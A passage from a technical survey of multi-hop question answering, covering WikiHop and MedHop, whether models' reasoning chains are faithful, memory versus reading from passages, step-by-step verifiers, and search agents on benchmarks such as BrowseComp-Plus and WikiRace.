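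The method trains two cooperating models. The *Ranker* selects passages and earns a reward for each one that fits into some chain between the question and the answer. The *Reasoner* reads a selected passage and predicts which entity links it to another passage in the chain. The Ranker earns an extra reward if the next passage it selects contains that entity. This encourages the Ranker to choose passages linked by an entity that the Reasoner can predict from the text over passages that just happen to share a name.

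| Correct chains chosen | HotpotQA | MedHop |
|---|---|---|
| Random chain | 40.3% | 56.0% |
| Each passage scored separately | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| Each choice depends on earlier ones | 84.7% | 59.3% |
| Ranker and Reasoner together | 87.2% | 62.6% |

The best method avoided about 79% of the errors that random choice makes on HotpotQA, but only 15% on MedHop. Even that small gain is uncertain. MedHop's development set has 342 questions, so the margin of error on each MedHop percentage must be at least five points in either direction.

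MedHop is harder partly because it offers more chains, about 30 per question compared with six in HotpotQA. Several of the 30 can be correct, so a random choice succeeds more than half the time. The training signal is weak because the Ranker receives its basic reward for any chain that connects the two drugs, correct or not. Making each choice depend on earlier ones did not help. Feng and colleagues explain that MedHop's candidate chains are already in strict order, so the model has no order left to work out.

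MedHop's long abstracts add to the difficulty because they can mention two proteins without describing an interaction between them. This was the main problem in the sample checked for Welbl and colleagues, and a model that only checks which names occur together can't detect it.

These figures measure how well a model recovers a route when the answer is already known. Feng and colleagues build the candidate chains from the question and the correct answer, so every chain ends at the right drug. A model that had to answer the question would usually face chains to eight other drugs as well. The 62.6% is therefore not comparable with EPAr's 60.3% accuracy on MedHop's test set, which is itself only 1.9 points better than always choosing the most frequent answer. (On the masked test set, where that trick fails, EPAr scored 41.6%, about eight points more than BiDAF.)

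### Whether the model used the route

The route a model gives through the passages can look convincing but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility*, how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. If the model's route matches a human's, that is evidence only of the route's plausibility.

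PathNet, the model from *Exploiting Explicit Paths for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension*, shows how the two can come apart. It finds paths from the question's subject to each candidate, usually through one intermediate entity, and adds up their scores:

$$P(c) = \sum_j \text{score}(p_{c,j})$$

Here $p_{c,j}$ is the $j$-th path to candidate $c$. For Zoo Lake, the path through Johannesburg and the path through South Africa both count toward Gauteng.

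In the sample of 50 correct answers described earlier, PathNet's top path made sense 62% of the time, compared with 46% for random paths to the correct answer. In the other 38%, the model answered correctly, but the path it weighted most heavily did not support the answer. A bad path can be more informative than a good one because it casts doubt on an answer that the accuracy score counts as a success.

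When PathNet was wrong, only 16.7% of its top paths were meaningful. A path counts as meaningful only if it really leads to the chosen answer, and such paths to wrong answers should be rare however the model works. The figure is therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the model doesn't just guess. A path's score can also depend on the candidate at its end. PathNet did slightly better with separate weights for the two halves of a path, and the paper suggests this may be because they let the model learn how likely a candidate is to be the answer to any question. A path to Gauteng could then score well because Gauteng is often the right answer.

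In the systems built by Long and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, the component that gives the answer reads only the selected sentences, so other passages can't influence it directly. But it may still rely on just one of those sentences, or on what it learned in training. On HotpotQA, for example, Wang and colleagues found that the first passage of a chain raised BERT's score by only about one point.

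The same uncertainty affects the written reasoning of language models, which *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) scores hop by hop, and the searches that agents issue. One way to investigate it is to remove part of the route and ask the question again. *REALHOP* turns this into a measure called the *Behavioral Necessity Rate*:

$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{|I^+|} \sum_{i \in I^+} \frac{1}{|H_i|} \sum_{h \in H_i} (1 - D_{ih})$$

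The set $I^+$ contains the questions that a model answers correctly with all the passages, and $H_i$ is the set of steps in question $i$'s labelled chain. $D_{ih}$ is 1 if the model still answers question $i$ correctly without the evidence for step $h$, and 0 otherwise. A BNR of 100% means that the model fails whenever the evidence for any step is missing.

Three language models tested in 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max) had an average BNR of 16.6% on HotpotQA, 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 27.4% on MuSiQue. Removing a similar amount of irrelevant text left their accuracy almost unchanged. So in most cases the models did not need a step that the labelled chain treats as essential. If they had printed the full chain next to their answers, it would still have looked like a perfect explanation.

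A low BNR doesn't prove that the models ignored the passages, though. As with the complete-chain gain, a model may follow the chain when it has every passage and rely on memory when one is missing. The chain printed with its original answer would then be faithful.

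## Language models given all the passages

Answering from memory is a bigger problem in tests of current language models than it was for the networks of 2018 to 2020, because current models have almost certainly trained on Wikipedia, the source of WikiHop's passages. Length is no longer much of an obstacle, since even the passages for an average MedHop question fit easily into a current model's prompt.

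### Five open models on WikiHop

Candussio (2026) tested five small open models on WikiHop questions in a University of Trieste master's thesis, *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*. The models were released in 2024 and had no special training for the dataset. Candussio took the first 1,000 questions and used one of the models, Phi-3-mini, to rewrite each query as an ordinary question. For example, "Occupation cao chong" becomes a question about Cao Chong's occupation.

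The thesis tests a method in which a model reviews its own answer in three steps:

1. The model picks a candidate immediately. Software blocks any output that isn't one of the candidates.
2. The model receives its first answer and explains which candidate it now thinks is correct.
3. The model receives the first answer and the explanation, then writes a final judgment. It may choose a candidate that neither of the earlier steps proposed.

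Phi-3-mini then works out which candidate the final judgment supports. These are the accuracies on 330 questions:

| Model | Immediate answer | After three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 12.7% | 33.0% |
| Phi-3-medium | 13.6% | 40.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 17.7% | 28.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.9% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 37.7% |

The immediate answers are barely better than random guessing, which scores 11.5% on WikiHop's test set. Even the best result after three steps is close to the 38.8% that Welbl and colleagues got by always choosing the most frequent answer for the relation.

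Scores on immediate answers probably reflect the answer format more than reading ability. Candussio used the same format for HotpotQA questions, with only the two relevant paragraphs and two possible answers. The models scored between 48% and 67% when they had to answer immediately, where chance is 50%, and between 81% and 92% after three steps. They could clearly read the paragraphs, even though their immediate answers didn't show it.

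The results after three steps have a different problem, because the models were given a summary instead of WikiHop's passages. Phi-3-mini wrote the summary under instructions to use fewer than 500 words. According to the thesis, the summarizer had the question, but the printed instructions don't include it. Without the question, a summarizer can't select the facts needed to answer it. For the gardens question, it might drop the fact that Mumbai is in India and keep the sunset views.

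The summaries may have been unnecessary. Candussio made them because the passages seemed too long for models limited to 4,000 tokens. Candussio counted only 92 of the 1,000 questions as having fewer than 3,500 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the average of about 1,400 in the dataset's own statistics. The sample is also selective, because Phi-3-mini finished its summary within the length limit for only 330 of the 1,000 questions.

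These scores therefore give little indication of how well language models can answer WikiHop questions from the full text. The human annotator's 74% is a better comparison for that test than the records above 80%, because the networks that set those records could learn patterns in WikiHop's labels during training. For example, the first training question asks what Juan Rossell was a participant of. The marked answer is "1996 summer olympics", but "olympic games" is also a candidate and is arguably correct.

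Candussio left out MedHop because it covers few topics and its answers are codes. In the released files, one question is what interacts with DB00773, and every candidate is another DrugBank code. The codes make it harder for a model to use what it has learned about drugs, but a model trained on DrugBank's pages may have learned some of the codes too.

### Separating memory from reading

The simplest control is to ask each question without its passages. *HopWeaver* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with questions that its own program wrote from Wikipedia. The program picks an article, finds an entity in it that could serve as a bridge, and searches for a second article with different information about that entity. A language model writes one question about each article and merges the two into a question that doesn't name the bridge. Because the questions are new, models can't have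 memorized them, though they may have memorized the facts.

The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right answer, based on 100 questions of each type:

| | Bridge, question only | Bridge, with documents | Comparison, question only | Comparison, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 51% | 69% | 94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 50% | 47% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 45% | 49% | 74% |
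| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 47% | 50% | 62% |

Without documents, GPT-4o answered almost three times as many bridge questions as the much smaller Qwen3-8B. When both could read the answer in the documents, they were only four points apart, which could easily be chance with 100 questions. So GPT-4o's advantage on bridge questions came mostly from what it already knew. On comparison questions, three of the four models did about as well without documents as a coin flip would.

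GPT-4o scored 22 percentage points higher on the bridge questions with the documents than without them, so it must have needed them for at least 22% of the questions. This doesn't show that it needed both documents, because Shen and colleagues gave the models either no documents or the complete set. A model that answered from the second document alone would produce the same gain. Barati and colleagues' complete-chain gain avoids this problem because they also tested each passage separately.

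MuSiQue was filtered in 2021 to remove questions that a model could answer from memory. Current models can answer more questions this way, so some of the questions that passed the filter would probably fail it today.

WikiHop's version with masked names would be another natural, though imperfect, control when testing a language model, but Candussio used the unmasked version.

The passages can also contradict what the model learned in training. If they placed Mumbai in Somalia, a model answering from memory would still choose India, while one following the passages would choose Somalia. CofCA uses passages of this kind with questions of two to four hops, and *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the datasets it compares with its own.

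A wrong answer on such a test is harder to interpret than a right one. A model that chooses India may have read every passage and followed the chain to Somalia, then rejected that answer because it conflicted with what the model learned in training. Invented places avoid this conflict because the model has learned nothing about them. ChainCheck's warning that models can detect edited text applies to both kinds of test.

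### Four hops without passages

Some newer tests provide no passages, so they measure how well models combine facts they already know, not how well they read. A model might also combine known facts on WikiHop instead of following the chain in the text.

Gu and colleagues created OmanicBench, a set of 967 four-step questions. They started from questions in MuSiQue, looked up related facts in a database derived from Wikipedia and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write more steps. At least one step in each question involves mathematics. Ten trained students then spent about 300 hours checking 1,172 candidate questions and rejected 205.

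One question asks about a political party in the country of the author of *Candida*. The party was founded a certain number of years before 1968, and that number is how many different committees of three can be formed from seven people. The steps are:

1. The author of *Candida* is Bernard Shaw.
2. Shaw was a citizen of Ireland.
3. Seven people can form 35 different committees of three.
4. The Irish party founded 35 years before 1968, in 1933, is Fine Gael.

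A model can skip half of this and doesn't need to know who wrote *Candida*, because the four possible answers (Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin) are all Irish. This may be a general weakness, because every question reuses the answer options of its last step, and good distractors for that step tend to reveal the answers to the earlier steps.

To find out where models fail, Gu and colleagues also asked each step separately, filling in the correct answers to earlier steps. These are the 2026 results for models with instructions to reason step by step:

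| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 95.7% | 92.7% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6% | 95.9% | 93.4% | 80.1% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.4% | 96.3% | 91.7% | 78.4% | 72.6% |

Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest on the full questions, at 77.0%. When it had to write the answer without seeing the options, it exactly matched the expected answer only 39.8% of the time. Part of that difference comes from correct answers worded differently, but the options clearly help.

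A model's step scores can be used to estimate how well it should do on the full question. If errors at different steps are independent, GPT-5.4 gets all four right with probability

$$0.938 \times 0.957 \times 0.927 \times 0.796 \approx 0.66$$

If it guesses among the four options whenever a step fails, it gains another $0.34 \times 0.25 \approx 0.08$, for a total of about 75%. The same calculation gives about 75% for Claude and 74% for Gemini. The actual scores are one to four points lower than these estimates. They are roughly consistent with models working through every step and guessing when a step fails, though other strategies could produce the same scores.

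All three models do worst on the fourth step. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of combining several facts, but the models already had the correct earlier answers when they attempted this step. In the *Candida* example, the last step requires knowing when the parties were founded and doing a subtraction, which is harder than naming a play's author.

To separate the two explanations, Gu and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they gave the models their own earlier answers, including the wrong ones, and left out steps that don't depend on an earlier answer. When models answered without written reasoning, their average error rate on the fourth step was 33.0%, only 4.7 points higher than with correct earlier answers, so most of the failures came from that step itself.

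Language models still have difficulty combining facts. When one model could answer every step of a question separately, it got the full question right only about 60% of the time if it answered directly. Reasoning step by step helps a model combine facts it knows, but doesn't supply missing ones. It raised that 60% figure by 21.9 points, but made almost no difference on questions where the model got three steps wrong.

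### Two hops in biomedicine

*BioHopR* (Kim, Abdulle and Wu, 2025) tests how well models chain biomedical facts from memory. Its subject is closer to MedHop's, but unlike MedHop, it gives models no research abstracts. The questions come from PrimeKG, a database of relationships between drugs, diseases, proteins and symptoms.

A one-hop question might ask for a side effect of troglitazone, a diabetes drug. The matching two-hop question asks for a side effect of a drug that treats type 2 diabetes, so the model has to identify a suitable drug itself. There are 2,494 one-hop and 7,633 two-hop questions, with an average of almost 37 accepted answers each. An answer counts as correct if a program rates it close enough in meaning to an accepted answer.

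| | One hop | Two hops | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 37.9% | 14.6% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 32.9% | 14.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1% | 14.6% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.6% | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| UltraMedical-8B | 13.8% | 5.2% | 2.3% |

The three OpenAI models have the same two-hop score, 14.57%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models may have the same reasoning capabilities, but an error in the data is more likely, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also have identical scores on each of the 12 types of two-hop question. The two large Llama models provide better evidence, because their scores fall by almost two thirds when they have to supply the intermediate drug, disease or protein.

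The Llama models answered about 9.5% of the two-hop questions correctly, but in only about half of those cases (4.9% of all two-hop questions) did they also answer the matching one-hop question correctly. In the other cases, they may have guessed a common side effect without identifying any drug, or they may have reached the answer by a different valid route. For example, a model that has little information about troglitazone can produce the name of another diabetes drug and then one of its side effects.

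The scoring is also unreliable. Several models gave liver damage as a side effect of troglitazone. PrimeKG lists 202 side effects for the drug, but the scoring didn't accept this answer, which Kim and colleagues describe as plausible. MedHop's labels have the same weakness. HuatuoGPT-o1, a 70-billion-parameter medical model, scored close to zero, apparently because its responses began with a statement that it would think about the question.

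### Checking each step against the passages

When a model has the passages, researchers can check whether the passages support each step of its reasoning. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) describes a system that does this while the model is still working on the question.

The model receives ten passages in random order and writes one step at a time. Each step should correspond to a single fact, meaning two entities and the relation between them. A second model, the verifier, then compares the step with the passages. If it finds a problem, it returns the type of error, an explanation and a suggestion for what to do next, and the first model tries again.

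One question asks whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The passages include one about Eden, a community in New York, and one about Lake Eden in Alberta, Canada. In its first step, the model made the familiar mistake of matching a name without checking what it referred to, and placed Lake Eden in New York. When the same model checked its own work, it accepted the step, but the separate verifier pointed to the passage about Alberta.

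Before testing the system, Kwon and colleagues had a language model search for a chain of facts from each question to its marked answer. It found no chain for 3.1% of the validation questions in HotpotQA, 7.2% in 2WikiMultiHopQA and 14.2% in MuSiQue. One question asks for the nationality of the director of *3000 Nights*. The passages describe her as Palestinian, but the marked answer is Lebanon. Some of the rejected questions were fine, so these percentages are only rough estimates of how many are faulty.

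The main test used 1,000 of the remaining questions from each dataset and five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct:

| Average accuracy | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 85.5% | 80.8% | 63.9% |
| Model checks itself | 83.7% | 78.6% | 63.3% |
| Separate verifier | 90.3% | 90.8% | 75.6% |

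One of the five was Llama 3.1 8B, which Candussio also tested on WikiHop. Without a verifier, it answered 53.4% of the MuSiQue questions and 78.9% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, even though it had no list of candidates to choose from. This also suggests that its 37.7% on WikiHop reflects the summaries more than the model.

Kwon and colleagues also tested two stronger models from 2026, but on only 100 questions per dataset. On MuSiQue, the verifier raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score from 71% to 76% and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's from 82% to 80%. Neither change is large enough to rule out chance. These scores aren't comparable with results on the original MuSiQue, because the researchers removed the questions they couldn't verify and reduced the number of passages from 20 to 10.

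The researchers say they are concerned that models can reach correct answers through invalid steps. But an increase in accuracy mostly shows that the verifier corrects wrong answers, not how many of the original correct answers relied on bad reasoning. The gain may also come partly from familiarity with the tests, since the verifier was trained on questions from the same three datasets.

The errors that the verifier found are only a rough guide to that number:

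- **Most are problems of procedure.** These make up 64.1% of the errors and include repeating an established fact or extracting one that isn't needed. Such steps are inefficient, but they can be true and still lead to a properly supported answer.
- **Some involve skipping a link.** One question asks which of two films had the director who died earlier. The model started with the death date of Chester Withey without first establishing that he had directed one of the films. He had, so the step was useful even though the verifier rejected it.
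- **Many occur early.** The first three steps account for 59.0% of the errors. This doesn't necessarily mean that early steps are harder, because every answer has a first step and far fewer have an eighth. The OmanicBench figures are error rates for each step, so the two results don't conflict.

Kwon and colleagues also removed one of the supporting passages from 100 questions in each dataset. Three of the open models still answered 44.9% of these questions correctly on average, which fits REALHOP's finding that models often don't need every step of a labelled chain.

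### Where the evidence is in a long text

WikiHop's passages come in random order, so two linked passages may be next to each other or far apart. If a model is worse at connecting passages that are far apart, its score will depend partly on that order.

Xiang, Han and Ding (2026), in *BRIDGE*, provide related evidence from long documents. They created 11,857 questions about 262 computer science papers, whose answers may require text, tables and figures from different pages. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 5. The table groups the questions by the last page that contains relevant evidence and gives the average grade under each model's best instructions:

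| Last page with evidence | ChatGPT-5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4.69 | 3.73 |
| 3–5 | 4.42 | 3.55 |
| 6–10 | 4.24 | 3.52 |
| 11–20 | 3.88 | 3.45 |

Gemini 3 shows a similar decline, from 4.37 when the evidence is on the first two pages to 3.35 when it is on pages 11 to 20. Too few questions have evidence after page 20 to draw conclusions.

The number of hops made much less difference, and at least in this dataset it is a poor measure of difficulty. ChatGPT-5 averaged 4.43 on two-hop questions and 4.42 on questions with three or more hops. It did worst on questions labelled one-hop, averaging 3.69, although there were only 212 of those.

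Part of the decline with page number may come from the kind of evidence found on later pages rather than from distance. Later pages of a paper contain different material from the first two, such as detailed results and appendices. ChatGPT-5 also did worse when the main evidence was in a table (4.10) than when it was in the text (4.63).

To isolate the effect of position, researchers would have to give a model the same passages in different orders. Wang and colleagues' comparison of ordered and shuffled HotpotQA pairs came close, but their fixed order also revealed which passage contained the answer.

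## Systems that search for the passages themselves

Most of the models described so far started with a set of passages already collected for the question. Without such a set, a system has to search a collection that may hold millions of documents, of which it can read only a tiny part. It must decide what to search for, which results to follow up and when it has enough information to answer.

Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, describe these decisions as a loop around a language model. At turn $t$, the model's input is

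$$C_t = [I, x, y_0, O_0, \ldots, y_{t-1}, O_{t-1}]$$

where $I$ stands for the instructions, $x$ is the question, each $y$ is one of the model's earlier outputs and each $O$ is the result that came back. The model then produces $y_t$, which is a new search, a request for more text around something it has already found, or the final answer.

Searching for passages counts as navigation here whenever a search depends on what the model has already read. Mistakes are more serious than in WikiHop, because a model that overlooks the Mumbai passage in a supplied set still has it in its input, while a system that never searches for Mumbai may never retrieve it.

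### Why one search can miss the second passage

*SHREK* (Syahfaril, Doan and Joshi, 2026) gives a two-hop example: "The band that composed Seek and Destroy collaborated with what symphony?" A passage about the song names the band, Metallica, and another about Metallica names the San Francisco Symphony.

A search on the question's wording should easily find the passage about the song, because the question contains the song's title. The Metallica passage is harder to find because the question doesn't name the band, and passages about other bands and orchestras may match the remaining words just as well. After reading about the song, however, a system can find the Metallica passage by searching for "Metallica symphony".

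*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which introduces a test based on 800 PDF documents, turns this idea into a formal condition. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of pages that a question requires, there should be no query $q'$ for which

$$\text{Retrieve}(q') \supseteq \mathcal{E}$$

Taken literally, this is too strict, because $q'$ can be any query, including one that contains the answer. A search for "Seek and Destroy Metallica San Francisco Symphony" would probably return both passages, but nobody could write it without knowing the answer. The relevant queries are those a searcher could write before reading anything.

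Whether a question needs a second search depends on the search tool. Syahfaril and colleagues ran one search per question with NV-Embed-v2, a neural network that compares texts by meaning. On average, the top five results contained 92.9% of the supporting passages for HotpotQA, 75.1% for 2WikiMultiHopQA and 67.4% for MuSiQue. Each HotpotQA question has two supporting passages, so the search must have found both for at least 85% of the questions. Most HotpotQA questions therefore don't need a second search in this setup, though they might in a larger collection.

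Syahfaril and colleagues built a system that follows extracted facts from one passage to the next and scores pairs of passages together. The Metallica passage can then rank highly because it completes the passage about the song. This scoring works for chains of two passages but is unreliable for three or four. In 32 of the 42 MuSiQue questions that the language model declined to answer from the retrieved passages, the system had found the first supporting passage but not the second.

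### Connecting two entities in WikiHop's articles

In an early study of this kind of search, *Learning Open Domain Multi-hop Search Using Reinforcement Learning*, Noriega-Atala, Surdeanu and Morrison (2022) took 6,880 of WikiHop's Wikipedia articles and trained a system to connect two given entities while reading as few documents as possible. In one of their examples, two documents connect the Aztecs to the Valley of Mexico: one describes the Aztecs as a pre-Columbian civilization, and the other places that civilization in the valley.

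At each step, the system picks one or two known entities and searches for documents that mention the single entity, both entities, or either one. A program adds the entities in those documents to a graph and links any two that occur within three sentences of each other. The search succeeds when the graph connects the two end points, and it fails after ten steps or if the system stops early.

Success earns a reward of 1,000. Otherwise, each document read costs 10, and a query that returns nothing new costs 100.

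The trained system succeeded on 39.0% of the test problems and read 304 documents per success, compared with 36.5% and 339 documents for the best simple rule. (The paper's text gives the number of problems as 369, but its breakdown lists 1,400, of which 670 are for testing. The totals in the results fit the larger figure.) The system succeeded on about 17 more of the 670 test problems than the rule, which is a fairly weak baseline. The rule picks two entities at random and searches for documents that mention both, or either one if there are none.

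Successful searches took just over two steps on average, while failed ones took 8.9 of the ten allowed, even though the system could stop early.

The task is also quite different from answering a WikiHop question. The system knows both end points from the start, and any chain of nearby names counts as a path, even if the text along it establishes nothing. The 39.0% measures how often a system can connect two names.

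### When a question needs more documents

In *WikiLoop*, Ming, Li and Que (2026) tested search on questions about 860 works by five Chinese prose writers. In their system, a language model turns the documents into a wiki of linked pages. To answer a question, the same model searches the wiki, opens pages and follows links. They trained the model for both jobs and rewarded changes to the wiki that helped it find answers later.

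They compared the system with two others. LLM-Wiki uses the same kind of wiki without this training. HippoRAG 2 builds a graph of facts from the documents and uses it to rank passages. Two people graded each system's answers to 200 questions from 0 to 3, without knowing which system had written them. The table groups the questions by how many documents they require and gives the scores as percentages of the maximum:

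| | One document (100 questions) | Two documents (60 questions) | Three or more (40 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | 67.7 | 39.4 | 30.8 |
| LLM-Wiki | 65.0 | 46.7 | 40.8 |
| WikiLoop | 67.3 | 57.8 | 50.8 |

The systems' scores differ by at most three points when one document is enough, but by up to 20 when a question needs three or more. The last column is based on only 40 questions, on which the systems scored 37, 49 and 61 points out of 120. But when a language model graded the answers to all 262 questions of this kind, the scores showed much the same pattern, at 28.0, 35.2 and 47.5.

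An average over all questions would largely hide this difference, because about 61% of the full test needs only one document. But the difference reflects more than navigation. All three systems answer with the same base model, Qwen3.5-9B, but they store and retrieve the documents differently, and WikiLoop's model had trained on other questions about the same works.

Ming and colleagues also report a more controlled comparison in which the wiki stayed the same and training raised the model's overall score from 58.2 to 60.8. The complete system, in which the model was also trained to build the wiki, scored 62.6. Better navigation thus seems to account for somewhat more of the total gain than the better wiki does.

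A question can require three documents without requiring a chain. For example, it might ask for examples from three essays, none of which leads to the others. The system would have to keep searching after finding the first example, but it wouldn't need a bridge entity.

The model stopped too soon, with incomplete evidence, on 18.9% of questions before the reinforcement learning for navigation and on 11.1% afterwards. The result depended heavily on the design of the reward. When Ming and colleagues penalized reading from the first step, as the 2022 study had done, the model stopped too soon on 24.2% of questions. In the version that reached 11.1%, they penalized reading only if the model found all the evidence.

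### Searching compared with receiving the right documents

Researchers can estimate how much worse a model does when it has to search by giving it the right documents and asking the same questions. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) allows this comparison, with 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of about six documents labelled as evidence, and annotators checked that these together were enough to answer it.

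The table shows the accuracy of two models from 2025. The neural search tool is Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which ranks documents by similarity in meaning:

| What the model could use | gpt-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 14.6% | 3.5% |
| Neural search | 35.4% | 10.4% |
| Neural search, with the option to open whole documents | 43.6% | 11.7% |
| All the evidence documents, no search | 93.5% | 83.3% |

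When gpt-4.1 had the documents, it could answer almost everything, so most of its failures came from the search conditions. But a better search tool recovered 21 points without any change to the model, so poor navigation can't account for the whole 79-point gap between the first and last rows.

Letting gpt-4.1 open whole documents added another eight points. Ordinary search results showed only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, none of these excerpts contained the answer, so a model could retrieve the right document without receiving the text it needed.

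The remaining 50 points or so include the effects of both bad navigation, such as searching for the wrong thing or stopping too soon, and distractors. A language model that already had the correct answer searched for the evidence documents, and people then checked the results. As in the 2018 experiment with gold chains, giving a system these documents removes much of the competition from wrong answers as well as the need to search.

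Qwen3-32B's low score with neural search is also weak evidence of how well it follows leads, because it hardly ever followed any. It made fewer than one search per question on average, although its instructions told it to use the search tool. It scored 25 points below gpt-4.1 with neural search, but only about ten points below when both had the documents.

Newer models have closed most of the gap on this test. Vuong and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 reached 94.9% while searching, slightly above gpt-4.1's score when it was given the documents. Perfect documents could raise GPT-5.4's accuracy by at most about five points.

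Even this result also depends on the *harness*, the software that runs a model's searches and chooses what text to show it. With two other harnesses, GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% and 91.5%. The best harness returned short extracts, let the model request the surrounding text, and reordered the search results with an additional ranking model.

Search remains much harder in some larger collections. On 232 questions about six million Wikipedia articles, GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with the best harness, averaging 42 searches per question. It found 57.9% of the labelled documents. The questions differ from those in BrowseComp-Plus, so the collection's size may not be the only reason for the lower score.

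*VELD-QA* (2026) compares newer models on long documents, giving them either the right pages or pages retrieved by a search. Every model did worse with retrieved pages. GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models did only slightly worse when the search had found all the right pages, but much worse when it had missed some. The Gemini models did much worse even when the search had found every page they needed, and they often cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. An overall gap between the two conditions can therefore be due to missing pages for one model and to misreading the retrieved pages for another.

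*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) separates these failures question by question on BrowseComp-Plus, which is more informative than subtracting one average from another. It counts a wrong answer as a failure to use evidence only if the system had already retrieved documents sufficient to answer correctly.

But a system can find the right documents without using what it reads in one to search for the next. For example, a BrowseComp-Plus question may ask for a person who matches five descriptions. A system could search for each description separately and look for a name that recurs in the results. It would need many searches, but none would have to depend on the result of another. Researchers could test for this by comparing an ordinary system with one that must write all its searches before it reads any documents.

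Agents may also make up for poor planning by searching more. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, the best agents were about as accurate as human searchers, but succeeded on largely different questions and relied on brute-force search. They scored nearly 20% below a condition with perfect retrieval. Only 17.3% of the questions need more than one page, so most of that gap probably has little to do with multi-hop search.

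### Following links to a target

In a game often called WikiRace, the player starts from one Wikipedia article and tries to reach another by clicking links, much as WikiHop's program did to build its chains. Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) tested language models on this game in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, using a network of 549,232 pages.

At each turn, a model gets the titles of the current page, the target page, the pages it has visited and up to 50 links. It picks one link and has 30 steps to reach the target. The difficulty depends on the shortest possible route, which is three or four steps in easy games, five or six in medium ones and seven or eight in hard ones. These are the success rates of some of the best models:

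| | Easy (200 games) | Medium (150 games) | Hard (100 games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0% | 69.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 95.0% | 66.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 60.0% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.0% | 56.7% | 16.0% |

Models often returned to pages they had already visited. Gemini 3 did so in 86% of the hard games and won about 10% of those, but it won every hard game in which it did not revisit a page. In the games that Ziomek and colleagues inspected, the model's reasoning nearly always included a note that it was repeating itself, yet it often carried on. They conclude that models plan well but struggle to change a plan that isn't working. The link between revisiting pages and losing is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a lost player has more time to revisit pages than one who reaches the target quickly.

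The game isolates the choice of the next page, but it doesn't test reading. The models see only titles, and they can succeed with general knowledge of how topics connect. Adding a summary of the current page did not consistently help the open models that Ziomek and colleagues tried. The player also knows the destination, whereas in WikiHop the reader has to find it.

The 50-link limit also makes some games easier, because when a page has more links, the program keeps those closest to the target. Only 29% of pages are affected, but they include the broad, well-connected ones that models tend to head for. When the program instead kept one of the best links and filled the rest of the list at random, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate in medium games fell from 53.0% to 33.3%, while GPT-5 Mini's barely changed.

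A system can also navigate without planning by always clicking the link that seems most similar to the target. Hickey, Knight and Bishop (2026) tested this strategy in *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?*, using models that turn text into vectors to compare meaning. On the full English Wikipedia, with a limit of 100 steps, many of these models succeeded about as often as the largest open language models that answered without written reasoning. The best language models in the study, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, succeeded about as often as the nine human players, but the humans needed fewer steps.

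Hickey and colleagues also counted the steps players took beyond the shortest route. The language models' counts fitted a geometric distribution, which results when a player has the same chance of finishing at every step. The human players' counts did not fit this distribution.
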